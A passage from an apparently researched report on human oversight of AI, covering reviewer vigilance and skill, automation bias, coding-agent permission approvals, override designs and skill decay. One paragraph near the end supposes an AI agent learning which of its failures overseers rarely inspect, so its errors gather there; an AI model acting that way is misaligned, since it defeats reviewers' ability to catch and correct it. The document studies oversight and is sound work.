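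Her chance of objecting to a correct output is q × Φ(−c). A reviewer who examines every case, with d′ = 2 and c = 1.645, catches Φ(0.355) of the errors, or about 64 percent, and objects to 5 percent of the correct outputs. The other rows of the table show how these rates change as the reviewer changes.

| Reviewer | q | d′ | c | Errors caught | Correct outputs she objects to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
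| At the start | 1 | 2 | 1.645 | 64% | 5% |
| Less skilled | 1 | 1.5 | 1.645 | 44% | 5% |
| Less thorough | 0.6 | 2 | 1.645 | 38% | 3% |
| More deferential | 1 | 2 | 2.145 | 44% | 2% |
| Less skilled and less thorough | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.645 | 27% | 3% |

The formula supports the fourth premise, though reviewers can make up for a partial loss of motivation or skill. A reviewer who examines 60 percent of cases can catch at most 60 percent of the errors, however skilled she is. Even a reviewer who tries hard will object to right and wrong outputs equally often if she has no skill (d′ = 0). But the less skilled reviewer in the table could get back to 64 percent by lowering her threshold to 1.145, though she would then object to 13 percent of correct outputs.

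Skill can also make up for some lost effort if it helps people choose which cases to examine. The 38 percent figure is for a reviewer who skips cases at random. If the 60 percent she examines include 90 percent of the errors, she catches 57 percent of all errors. Experienced staff in the radiation oncology study described working this way, trusting the AI's plan in routine cases and taking more care over unusual ones.

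Each kind of loss needs a different remedy. A refresher course would have done little for Melissa Beebe, for example, because she was already sure that her alert was wrong. Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for all three kinds. Regular work without the AI maintains skill. Enforced breaks and rotation between tasks help people stay attentive. Deference should fall if employers drop output targets that discourage scrutiny and appoint reviewers who don't benefit from approving the AI's work.

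An employer has to know what went wrong before choosing a remedy. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an AI's output to see whether reviewers catch them. A hospital could do this safely with simulated patients. If nurses miss the planted errors without opening the chart, they have stopped looking. If they open the chart but rarely object to any alert, right or wrong, they are probably deferring. If they object to as many correct alerts as before but fewer false ones, their skill has declined. However, Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and in the experiments that Deci and Ryan reviewed, surveillance lowered people's interest.

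### Effort and the quality of the AI

People may check less when they expect the AI to be right. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who uses AI to decide which applicants to interview. A correct decision is worth 1 to her. Studying the application properly guarantees a correct decision, but the effort lowers that value by, say, 0.2. If the AI's signal leaves her 70 percent sure, following it is worth 0.7 and studying the application is worth 0.8, so she studies it. If a more precise AI leaves her 90 percent sure, she follows it and is wrong one time in ten. The more precise AI leads to worse decisions, even though she is no lazier or less skilled than before.

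Dell'Acqua tested this idea with 181 professional recruiters, each of whom judged 44 applications. The applications came from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical ability, and the recruiters had to pick out the applicants who were good at mathematics. They received their usual hourly rate and up to $20 more for accuracy. Some worked alone, and the others were each given one of three AI systems and knew roughly how accurate it was. The table covers the last 32 applications, which the recruiters judged after practising with feedback.

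| AI's accuracy | Followed the AI | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Almost perfect | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters spent much less time on each application with the 85 percent AI than with the 75 percent one, as Dell'Acqua had predicted. But those with the 85 percent AI spent about as long as recruiters who had no AI. The paper's title suggests that a good AI makes people less attentive, but these figures suggest that a mediocre one makes them work harder. Recruiters with the 75 percent AI may have spent the extra time weighing its recommendation, since all the groups opened about the same number of sections in each application.

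The evidence that a better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5), though the gap was borderline significant on a scale that also counted how confident recruiters were. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, partly because the recruiters read almost identical descriptions of the two systems. He is more optimistic about the result on time. The recruiter study reports overall accuracy, not how often recruiters caught the AI's mistakes, so it is evidence about q but doesn't test the whole formula.

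A larger test comes from software, where AI coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked with the company's coding agent. Once in each session, the researchers changed the text of a permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Assuming that anyone who read the command would have refused it, about one tester in seven read it.

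Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Nobody forgets what a dangerous command looks like during one session, so the drop suggests that testers made less effort as they went on, unless those who got through 50 requests were hasty from the start. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the figures to support a product that replaces most of these requests with an automated check. But real users have a similar habit, approving 97 percent of permission requests in Anthropic's records.

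Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions carelessly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved some type of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking closely, compared with 67 percent of other developers. The difference was not significant. Careful code review can't make up for careless approval, because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

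Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how much people used agents. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical harm also reported approving more without close review. The survey relies on self-reports and can't show what caused these differences, but it suggests that warnings alone are a poor way to get people to put more effort into review.

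The volume of code is part of the problem. In the same survey, 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) mentions a developer whose weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. If a reviewer has much more code to check but no more time, q falls even when she cares as much as ever.

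### Skill and the paradox of supervision

Some people who build AI systems worry about losing the skill to check them. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). More than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20 percent of their work to Claude, the company's AI, so most of them were supervising it for much of the day. The study describes a "paradox of supervision", much like Bainbridge's irony, in which people who rely on Claude may lose the coding skills they need to supervise it.

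One security engineer described an error that takes skill to catch. Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind a talented junior engineer might suggest. An inexperienced reviewer would probably have thought it clever and missed the danger, even after reading it carefully. In the formula, that reviewer's q would be 1 and their d′ close to zero.

Other employees were less worried. One said their skills were certainly declining but would come back if needed. Another doubted that programming would ever return to the way it was before AI. These are reasonable answers to the fear that people will be unable to write code, but they don't address oversight, because someone has to judge the AI's code even if nobody writes code by hand again. A colleague made this distinction, saying they worried less about doing the tasks alone than about using AI safely for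 them. Some engineers occasionally worked without Claude to keep their skills sharp.

The study can't show whether anyone's d′ had fallen. Its answers were neither anonymous nor independent of the company, and the models of August 2025 are long out of date. The usage records, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, show that people had fewer occasions to check. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21 on average, and human messages per session fell by a third.

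Some evidence suggests that working through an agent leaves people less able to judge the result. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a study by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. When they later had to extend the program without the agent, they lost most of their advantage. This is missed learning, as in Anthropic's experiment on an unfamiliar programming library. It could matter a great deal for oversight, because people would have to check the code they had failed to understand.

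Reviewers also weaken their own judgment by relying on the wrong signs. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a fluent style or the presence of citations as evidence that an AI's answer was accurate. Experienced developers have treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time, but they lower d′, the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, wherever wrong answers are as fluent as correct ones or as likely to pass tests. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51 percent of developers said problems were hard to spot in plausible-looking code.

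### Automation bias and the child-welfare hotline

Research on automation bias long predates today's AI. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides the mistakes this bias causes into *commission errors*, such as drawing blood after a false sepsis alert, and *omission errors*, such as overlooking a septic patient because no alert appeared. Either error can happen because people don't check, which lowers q, or because they check and then defer to the machine, which raises c.

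The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. Pilots in highly automated cockpits are a standard example of experts with this bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied on automation more when tasks were complex or time was short, and showed less bias when they had to account to others for their decisions.

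Their own study describes experts who did resist wrong scores. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a program that gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20. If the program predicted a high enough risk that a child would have to leave home, the screen marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. This was AI direction under almost the same rule that Beebe described.

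For a time, a technical fault gave the program wrong information about some families, so some scores were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports. Workers investigated 66 percent of all cases marked mandatory but only 57 percent of those marked by mistake, even though they needed a supervisor's approval each time they declined to investigate a marked case.

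Workers did better when the program made a case look too safe. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. Their suspicions were often right, as more than half of the investigations into these underrated cases led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent for other cases with the same displayed scores.

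This is good evidence that people under AI direction can keep their judgment. Few seem to have deferred blindly, and supervisors evidently gave permission often enough to make asking worthwhile. The evidence that they recognised mistaken flags is weaker, since they also declined about a third of flagged cases overall and may simply have been willing to say no. A wrong score also did not necessarily mean a wrong decision, because workers had to consider more than risk, such as what the caller had told them.

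De-Arteaga and colleagues offer two likely reasons for the good result. The workers could still see the original records, which contained the correct information, and they had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. Both would help them tell correct scores from wrong ones. The study covers less than a year and a half of work with the program, so it can't show whether the same people would have done as well after ten years, or whether new staff who had always seen a score would have.

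### Overseers who were never good at it

The erosion argument assumes that experts start out as useful overseers, but critics can reply that most people were bad at the job from the start. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that people mostly can't do the oversight that policies require of them, so these policies lend legitimacy to faulty systems. Gaube and colleagues cite him when they warn that oversight may not be humanly possible in some settings. The testers caught 17 percent of dangerous commands early in their sessions, so they had little vigilance to lose.

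Adding a person can even make the results worse. Margondai and colleagues discuss Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments and conclude that people and AI together often do worse than whichever of them does better alone. Collins finds the same pattern in Dell'Acqua's results. Recruiters who used the more accurate of two imperfect AI systems were right 74 percent of the time, but they would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had always followed it.

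By this formula, a good reviewer can introduce more errors than she removes. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs and 50 are wrong. The reviewer from the first row of the table catches 32 of the errors but also objects to about 48 of the 950 correct outputs. If each objection reverses the output, the total rises from 50 errors to about 66. At these rates, her review reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than about 7 percent of the time.

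She could do better by demanding more evidence. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold for her is about 2.5, which would reduce the number of errors to about 40. But she would then catch only 32 percent of the AI's errors. A fully attentive, skilled and sensible reviewer of a good AI would let two thirds of its errors pass, without any erosion at all. The more accurate the AI becomes, the more she should defer to it. (Where a missed infection is far worse than an unnecessary blood test, she should still object on weaker evidence.)

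AI systems also outperform experts on a growing number of tasks. Margondai and colleagues describe a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023 on which experts with doctorates scored 65 percent and the best model scored 39 percent. Within about a year, the best models had overtaken the experts. In another test, an AI system solved at least 80 percent of 304 difficult medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20 percent. The physicians were at a disadvantage because they were generalists working without colleagues or a search engine, and some of the researchers worked with the company whose system they tested. Even so, a hospital that puts a physician in charge of an AI system that diagnoses better than she does needs to explain what she is supposed to contribute.

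Together, these points are a serious challenge to the erosion argument. If people already catch few errors and spoil some correct outputs, losing their skill does little harm. Automated checks might be a better use of the money spent on preserving that skill. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that testers saw.

The evidence from pooled experiments is less decisive than it sounds. Margondai and colleagues point out that most of the 106 experiments predate the latest language models and used simple systems, and that the results varied enormously. Dell'Acqua's recruiters saw only a short summary of each applicant, so they probably had little information that the AI lacked. Experiments like this one test whether people improve on a machine that has the same information, and we should expect people to contribute least in that situation.

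### The errors that experts still catch

An overseer can be less accurate than an AI and still catch many of its errors, as long as the two make different mistakes. Suppose an AI is wrong on 10 of 1,000 patients, and a nurse working alone would be wrong on 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, she will be right on nine of the ten patients the AI gets wrong. She will also disagree with it on 99 patients when it is right. Letting her overrule the AI would add more errors than it fixed, but reviewing those 108 patients again could catch nine of the ten errors.

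That calculation is too hopeful if the AI and the nurse tend to be wrong about the same patients. She might then be right about only one or two of the ten. An overseer's contribution therefore depends less on beating the AI on average than on being able to see things it misses. In Allegheny County, for example, a more sophisticated program would have failed in the same way if it had received the same wrong information, but the workers could look at the records and had notes from the call. Similarly, Adam Hart caught a dangerous order because he saw a catheter and knew what it meant.

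People also know what they want done. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, but only 3 percent of its requests for permission. Some users may have rejected plans because they changed their minds, but the rejections show that people do push back when checking whether the agent has understood them. Similarly, 65 percent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task and 51 percent when it changed more than they had asked, compared with 34 percent when it was about to run a risky command.

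An automated check seems better suited to recognising dangerous commands. It missed 116 of the commands in Anthropic's experiment, and the testers caught six of those. Adding the testers' review to the automated check would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers were barely paying attention, so the result doesn't show what an alert security engineer could add, but it gives little support for asking developers to approve every command.

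Some developers already divide the work this way. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who had agents review code over several rounds before reviewing it themselves, because "agents and humans catch different types of errors". Nobody in that study measured which errors each caught, so a developer may be wrong about where human review helps. The division also depends on the system, so experts would have to revise it as AI improves.

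The fourth premise therefore holds for fewer kinds of errors than the argument implies. Experts can safely lose some skills, such as recognising familiar mistakes that software finds more reliably. But they still need the skill to interpret what the AI can't detect, and enough motivation to look for it.

Both would matter more if an AI agent learned which failures its overseer is unlikely to inspect. Mitchell and colleagues worry that this could happen, especially if developers train the agent on people's approvals. Its errors would then collect in the cases nobody examines. A reviewer who looked closely at 60 percent of the agent's work might catch almost none of its mistakes, even though her record would show careful reviews.

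## Arrangements that leave the expert the decision

If AI direction harms experts by taking decisions away from them, the obvious remedy is to give the decisions back. Many employers would say they already leave decisions to their experts. The hospitals where the nurses Melissa Beebe and Adam Hart worked said so too, but the two nurses experienced something different.

### Nominal and usable overrides

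An override is *nominal* if the rules allow it but people can't realistically use it. For it to be *usable*, they must be able to depart from the AI's output without penalty, have time to check it, and see enough of the reasons behind it to judge whether they apply. Beebe feared discipline and couldn't see why her alert had fired. A developer who gets 50 permission requests in a session can refuse any of them without penalty but has little time to read each one.

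A rule's wording is a poor guide to which kind of override people have. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to decline a "mandatory" case, which sounds like a weak right to override, yet they declined about a third of such cases.

Overrides that exist only in name can also mislead the public. Margondai and colleagues note that Ben Green surveyed 41 government policies on oversight and thought they create a false sense of security. They add that others have since used his argument against the AI Act's requirement that oversight be effective.

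### Couriers who chose their orders

Kyung's *Algorithm As Boss Or Coworker?* reports a field experiment with food couriers that tested what happens when people under AI direction regain some discretion. The couriers were members of one of Asia's largest delivery riders' unions, and all worked for the app with the largest market share. The experiment randomly split them into three groups. In the first, the algorithm assigned each order and the rider had no say. In the second, which Kyung calls collaborative control, riders chose from a list of orders the AI recommended. The third group worked without the AI.

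Riders who chose from the list took longer to deliver than riders with assigned orders, but they made more profit for the distance they travelled. They also reported more autonomy and proficiency than either other group. Surprisingly, they felt more autonomous than riders with no AI, who presumably had the most discretion. This is consistent with self-determination theory, in which autonomy depends on whether people endorse what they are doing. A good shortlist may make it easier to find an order worth taking.

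This is good evidence that a limited choice can improve how people experience algorithmic control, because the choice was assigned at random among riders doing their real job. Kyung reports the direction of the differences but not their size. Proficiency means how capable the riders felt, which may differ from how capable they were. Union members may resent algorithmic control more than other riders do. The slower deliveries may have hurt customers and restaurants, while the riders kept the extra profit.

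The algorithm only assigned tasks, so the experiment is less like a sepsis alert than it seems. A closer equivalent would be software that lists the patients who most need attention and lets the nurse decide whom to see first.

### The same algorithm under another name

An employer could also leave the rules alone and describe the AI in friendlier terms. *The Effects of Autonomy and Task meaning in Algorithmic Management of Crowdwork* (Toyoda, Lucas and Gratch, 2020) tested this with 560 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers counted two kinds of cells in at least 25 microscope images, and an algorithm showed them how their counts compared with other people's. Half of the workers were told that the algorithm was their supervisor, and its messages said what they "must" do. The others were told that it was a support agent, and its messages said what they "may wish" to do. Half of each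 group were told that they were looking for malaria parasites, a leading killer of young children. The rest counted "target objects" for no stated reason.

Toyoda and colleagues measured engagement by how closely a worker's counts rose and fell with the true numbers. A perfect match would score 1.

| | AI described as supervisor | AI described as support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Workers knew the purpose | 0.70 | 0.77 |
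| Workers did not know the purpose | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The friendlier description helped when the work had a purpose, but the difference was borderline (p = 0.067). It did harm when the work had no purpose, and the evidence for that is stronger (p = 0.005). Workers' ratings of their own motivation and effort didn't differ, though most rated both so highly that there was little room for a difference.

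Nursing has an obvious purpose, so nurses should be more like the workers in the top row. But knowing that the work concerned malaria also led workers to overcount infected cells by more than workers who didn't know. They seem to have accepted weaker evidence of infection. A hospital that tells its nurses only how quickly sepsis kills might therefore make them less willing to overrule a false alert. To avoid this, it would also have to explain what false alerts do to patients.

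### Approving and deciding

People who can reject an AI's work may still have little influence on it. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone and another the next day with ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot. All of them could reject what the chatbot wrote, but they had different roles:

- *Human Confirmation*: the chatbot produced the idea, outline, draft and edits, and the student could only accept or reject them.
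- *Human Creativity*: the student came up with the idea and outline, and the chatbot did the drafting and editing.
- *Copilot*: the student and the chatbot worked together throughout.

Students who could only approve were less satisfied with the AI's help, and one felt "super removed from the content of the story". They rated the flexibility of the process 5.1 out of 7 on the first day and 4.3 on the second. Their stories also lost 0.43 points in overall quality on a seven-point scale compared with the Copilot group's. The gap with the Human Creativity group was smaller and not quite significant. Giving students a larger role didn't slow them down, since all three groups took about the same time.

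The students who had written best on their own did worse as approvers than in the other two roles. This matters for experts, who have the most to contribute and so the most to lose when they can only approve. The differences in satisfaction between groups were no longer significant once Hosanagar and Ahn adjusted for the first day's ratings, which weakens that evidence. They also barred approvers from offering ideas, which few employers would do. The study did not test whether the students' own writing suffered or whether they noticed the chatbot's mistakes.

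An experiment on factory training compares AI direction with AI advice more directly, and it did test skill. In *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect*, Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues (2024) had 102 undergraduates play the last worker on a snowshoe assembly line at a training factory in France. Each student checked 30 nearly finished snowshoes, six of which had a fault, and completed the good ones. Some trained without AI, some carried out an AI's decision about whether each snowshoe was faulty, and the rest got a suggestion from the AI and decided for themselves. All the students then checked another 30 snowshoes without AI.

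Students who had carried out the AI's decisions were worse at telling good snowshoes from faulty ones than students who had made their own decisions. Those who had received suggestions did about as well as those who had trained without AI. The suggestions therefore neither reduced nor improved their skill, much like the tutor's hints in Bastani and colleagues' experiment.

Motivation followed a similar pattern. Students who got suggestions reported more autonomy than those who got decisions and saw more point in the task, but did not find it more interesting. All three groups felt about equally competent during training, with average ratings above 4.25 out of 5, so the students who were learning least were unaware of it.

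The experiment supports the erosion argument on both motivation and skill, but the test of skill was small. The reported statistics imply that only about 33 students in the larger study took this version of the test, or 11 per group. The two AIs also differed in accuracy, and the students knew this. The AI that made decisions was always right, while the one that made suggestions missed one fault in six. Students who received suggestions may therefore have kept looking because the AI was fallible rather than because the decision was theirs. However, a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and others, which Passalacqua and colleagues cite, suggests that who makes the decision does matter. It found that people coped worse with a failure when the automation had been choosing what to do than when it had only been gathering or analysing information.

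### How little control people need

Another reason for companies to allow overrides is that people may otherwise refuse to use the software. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict high-school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. Participants could rely on their own forecasts or a statistical model's, and they earned more if the forecasts were accurate. They knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

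In the first study, only 32 percent of people chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 points, 76 percent chose it. Their forecasts also became more accurate, because the model forecast better than most people did. In a second study, with 816 people, Dietvorst and colleagues varied how much people could change the forecasts.

| Permitted change to each forecast | Share who chose the model |
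|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 points | 68% |
| Up to 5 points | 71% |
| Up to 10 points | 71% |

People were almost as willing to use the model when they could move its forecasts by only two points as when they could move them by ten, even though two points does little to correct a forecast that is off by 17.5. They wanted some control but hardly cared how much. In a third study, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to think the model forecast better than they did. Those who could make only limited changes were about as satisfied as those who could change the forecasts freely.

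A token amount of control made people happier and more reliant on the algorithm. That is useful for a company whose algorithm forecasts better than its staff, but it is a warning for oversight. Suppose a hospital lets nurses attach a comment to a sepsis alert but still requires them to draw the blood. If nurses react as these participants did, they will resent the alerts less and perhaps question fewer of them. The hospital might then take their higher satisfaction as a sign that oversight had improved.

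### The price of overrides

Letting experts override an algorithm can also make decisions worse, because people often override it when it is right. Dietvorst and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people's adjustments made an algorithm's forecasts less accurate. Experience doesn't necessarily help. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that experienced forecasters gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

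In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool's decisions. The usual argument for allowing overrides is that managers may know things the tool doesn't. The merchants' overrides lowered profits overall but raised them on products whose sales were still growing. For these products, past sales are probably a poor guide to demand, so a merchant's own knowledge is worth more.

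Removing overrides altogether is also risky, because an unsupervised algorithm can make errors that almost any shopkeeper would catch at a glance. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, gives examples from pricing. One algorithm priced a textbook at $23 million. Another priced thousands of products at a penny, and many small sellers lost up to £100,000.

An employer could try to keep the benefit and limit the harm by restricting overrides. A cap on the size of each change would be the wrong restriction for oversight, because someone who can move a price by only 10 percent can't correct a $23 million textbook price. Dietvorst and colleagues also tested a limit on how often people could intervene. Participants could replace 10 of the model's 20 forecasts with any number they liked, and 73 percent chose the model on those terms, nearly as many as with the 10-point cap.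 This limit allows large corrections and gives people a reason to save them for the worst errors. It would be dangerous on a hospital ward, though, where a nurse might use up her overrides before a patient needed one.

### Judging before the AI answers

Even people who are free to disagree with an AI may not do so if they see its answer first. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, one group saw the model's forecast for each student and could then enter any forecast they liked. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 points on average, compared with 18.7 points for people who hadn't seen the model's forecasts.

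We can use these figures to estimate how strongly the model influenced people. Suppose each person's final forecast is a mixture of the model's forecast and the one they would have made alone:

final forecast = w × (model's forecast) + (1 − w) × (own forecast)

Here w is the weight on the model's forecast. The gap between a person's final forecast and the model's is 1 − w times what it would have been if the person had forecast alone. So 1 − w = 8.2/18.7 = 0.44 and w = 0.56, which means people moved more than halfway towards the model's forecast. If the model ranks a student 40 points too high, someone who would have judged that student perfectly alone ends up about 22 points too high after seeing the model's answer. She might not notice a problem, because she never wrote down her own forecast to compare with the model's.

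The same influence made people more accurate on average, because the model's forecasts were better than theirs. If experts judge first, it is therefore safer for their employer to have cases reviewed when their answers differ widely from the model's than to simply use the experts' answers. Judging first also keeps experts in practice.

*Cognitive forcing* designs make people think before they accept an AI's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to make meals lower in carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One design made people decide before they saw the suggestion and then let them change their decision, another made them wait for the suggestion, and a third showed it only if they asked. People using these designs accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people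 who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy demanding thinking, so the designs may do the least for people who most need prompting to think carefully. In the forecasting studies, people liked a form of control that increased their reliance on an algorithm. Together, these findings suggest that user satisfaction is a bad way to choose between oversight designs.

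When an AI sends an alert, it is hard for experts to form their own judgment first, because the alert reveals the AI's opinion. INSEAD Knowledge describes a possible compromise called an attention signal, which tells people that a decision is important without telling them what to decide. The researchers, who studied learners, suggest that such signals keep people engaged without making them over-reliant. A sepsis program could prompt a nurse to examine a particular patient and record her opinion before it shows its own assessment. That would take a few minutes, and the hospital would have to decide whether the delay is safe for patients with sepsis.

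### Three months of overseeing a chatbot

Most of these experiments ended within a day or two. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw a chatbot that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on the chatbot's behaviour. The researchers attended the tutors' weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave them four questionnaires.

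The tutors had plenty of discretion over what to look for and when to do the work, and they found the workload manageable. But they found the task repetitive and, above all, did not know whether their feedback changed anything. The chatbot kept answering students as before because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before using it, so the tutors had almost no causal power, in the terms of Sterz and colleagues.

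In the ninth week, Faas and colleagues changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors and send messages to students. Tutors also began receiving comments on their own feedback, and the researchers revised the chatbot's instructions once to reflect what the tutors had said. The tutors most valued the filter, which let them pick the more interesting conversations, and the page for sharing them. Seven of the eight tutors gave higher ratings for mastery, meaning how well they understood the task and their effect on it. But the tutors still doubted that their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can fix this if the organisation doesn't act on what its overseers report.

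The tutors also lacked a common standard. One noticed having treated the same behaviour as a problem in one conversation and as the opposite in another. Nobody had decided how much help the chatbot should give, so there was no way to tell which judgment was wrong. Faas and colleagues argue that the people in charge of the system must settle such questions, because otherwise whichever overseer reads the conversation will decide them.

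The researchers also warn about something the tutors enjoyed, learning from the chatbot's answers. An overseer who learns the job from an AI may start to judge the AI by its own standards. The study had eight tutors, no comparison group and only about three weeks with the new interface, so it can't establish what caused any change in the ratings. It is more useful as an example of people who had autonomy, time and no penalty for objecting, but still lost interest because their objections had so little effect.

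### Satisfaction, skill and caught errors

Whether leaving experts the decision protects oversight depends on three outcomes that researchers have rarely measured together.

| Study | Motivation or satisfaction | Skill without the AI | AI errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyung | Autonomy and felt proficiency | No | No |
| Toyoda and colleagues | Motivation, effort and engagement | No | No |
| Hosanagar and Ahn | Satisfaction | No | No |
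| Passalacqua and colleagues | Autonomy and motivation | Yes, straight after training | No |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Satisfaction, in the third study | No | No, only overall accuracy |
| Kesavan and Kushwaha | No | No | No, only profit |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Ratings of each design | No | Yes, as wrong suggestions not followed |
| Faas and colleagues | Yes, over three months | No | No |

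The snowshoe experiment doesn't belong in the last column, because its students looked for faults in snowshoes when they no longer had the AI. Nobody asked them to notice that the AI itself was wrong. That is harder than finding faults in snowshoes in one respect, because seeing the AI's answer makes people more likely to accept it.

The evidence is strongest on how people feel. Several experiments found that people prefer to have a say, and one small experiment found that deciding for themselves also helped trainees learn. The only direct evidence on catching AI errors comes from people planning meals online. Having to think first helped them, but this requires effort from experts as well as giving them freedom. To benefit from a nurse's judgment, a hospital would have to ask for it before showing her the AI's answer, and then take it into account.

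## Why organizations let checking skill run down, and rules that require practice

Regular practice without the AI could keep experts skilled, and a second checker could catch what they miss. The fifth premise of the erosion argument is that no such measure makes up for the lost skill. Whether that is true depends largely on employers, because practice takes time and money now and helps only if something goes wrong later. An employer that knows exactly how fast its staff are losing skill may still decide that practice isn't worth it.

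### How a better checker weakens its backup

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models this decision. In its example, staff use an automated checker to help review changes to an important software service. They sometimes have to find the errors alone, because the checker is unavailable or the software has changed in ways the checker can't analyse.

The model treats skill as a stock that shrinks over time and that practice and training refill:

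next period's skill = s × K + u

- K is the staff's current skill at telling errors from correct work.
- s is the share of that skill that survives to the next period.
- u is the new skill from practice and training. It counts only from the next period, so a company can't acquire it at the moment it needs it.

Practice is expensive because people do by hand what the AI would do faster.

Skill and the checker together determine d′, the measure from signal detection theory of how well the staff tell right from wrong. In the units of Gan and Gan's illustration,

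d′² = 0.25 + K + G

where 0.25 stands for what people without special training can see, and G is the checker's contribution, which drops to zero when it fails. If the staff object to 5 percent of correct work, they catch a share Φ(d′ − 1.645) of the errors.

Under the formula, a better checker makes extra skill less valuable. Suppose a company could raise its staff's skill, K, from 2 to 3. With a weak checker (G = 2.25), the share of errors caught would rise from 68 to 76 percent. With a strong one (G = 16), it would rise only from 99.6 to 99.7 percent. The gain would be largest with no checker, from 44 to 56 percent. But in the illustration the checker is down only a fifth of the time, so a company with a strong checker has little reason to pay for practice.

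Gan and Gan calculate what each company would do if it minimised the combined cost of practice, training and missed errors. The table shows the results when the checker fails after working for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
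| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

When the strong checker fails, the staff catch 21.5 percent of errors, not much more than the 12.6 percent that people without special training would catch. In the model, the company foresees this loss of skill and bears the full harm of every missed error, so carelessness doesn't explain the decline. The company starts retraining as soon as the checker fails, which is why most of the gap closes within ten periods.

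Over a long run of good and bad periods, the company with the strong checker misses 8.8 percent of all errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the company with the weak checker. But when the checker fails, it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for the other company. In this model the fifth premise is therefore false if we judge by the average, because the better checker more than makes up for the lost skill, but true if we need people who can take over when the checker fails.

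Gaube and colleagues call taking over in this way *handover*. They distinguish it from *error detection*, which means noticing that a system is wrong while it is still running. Gan and Gan's failure figures cover handover, so we can't use them to estimate how many false sepsis alerts a nurse would recognise.

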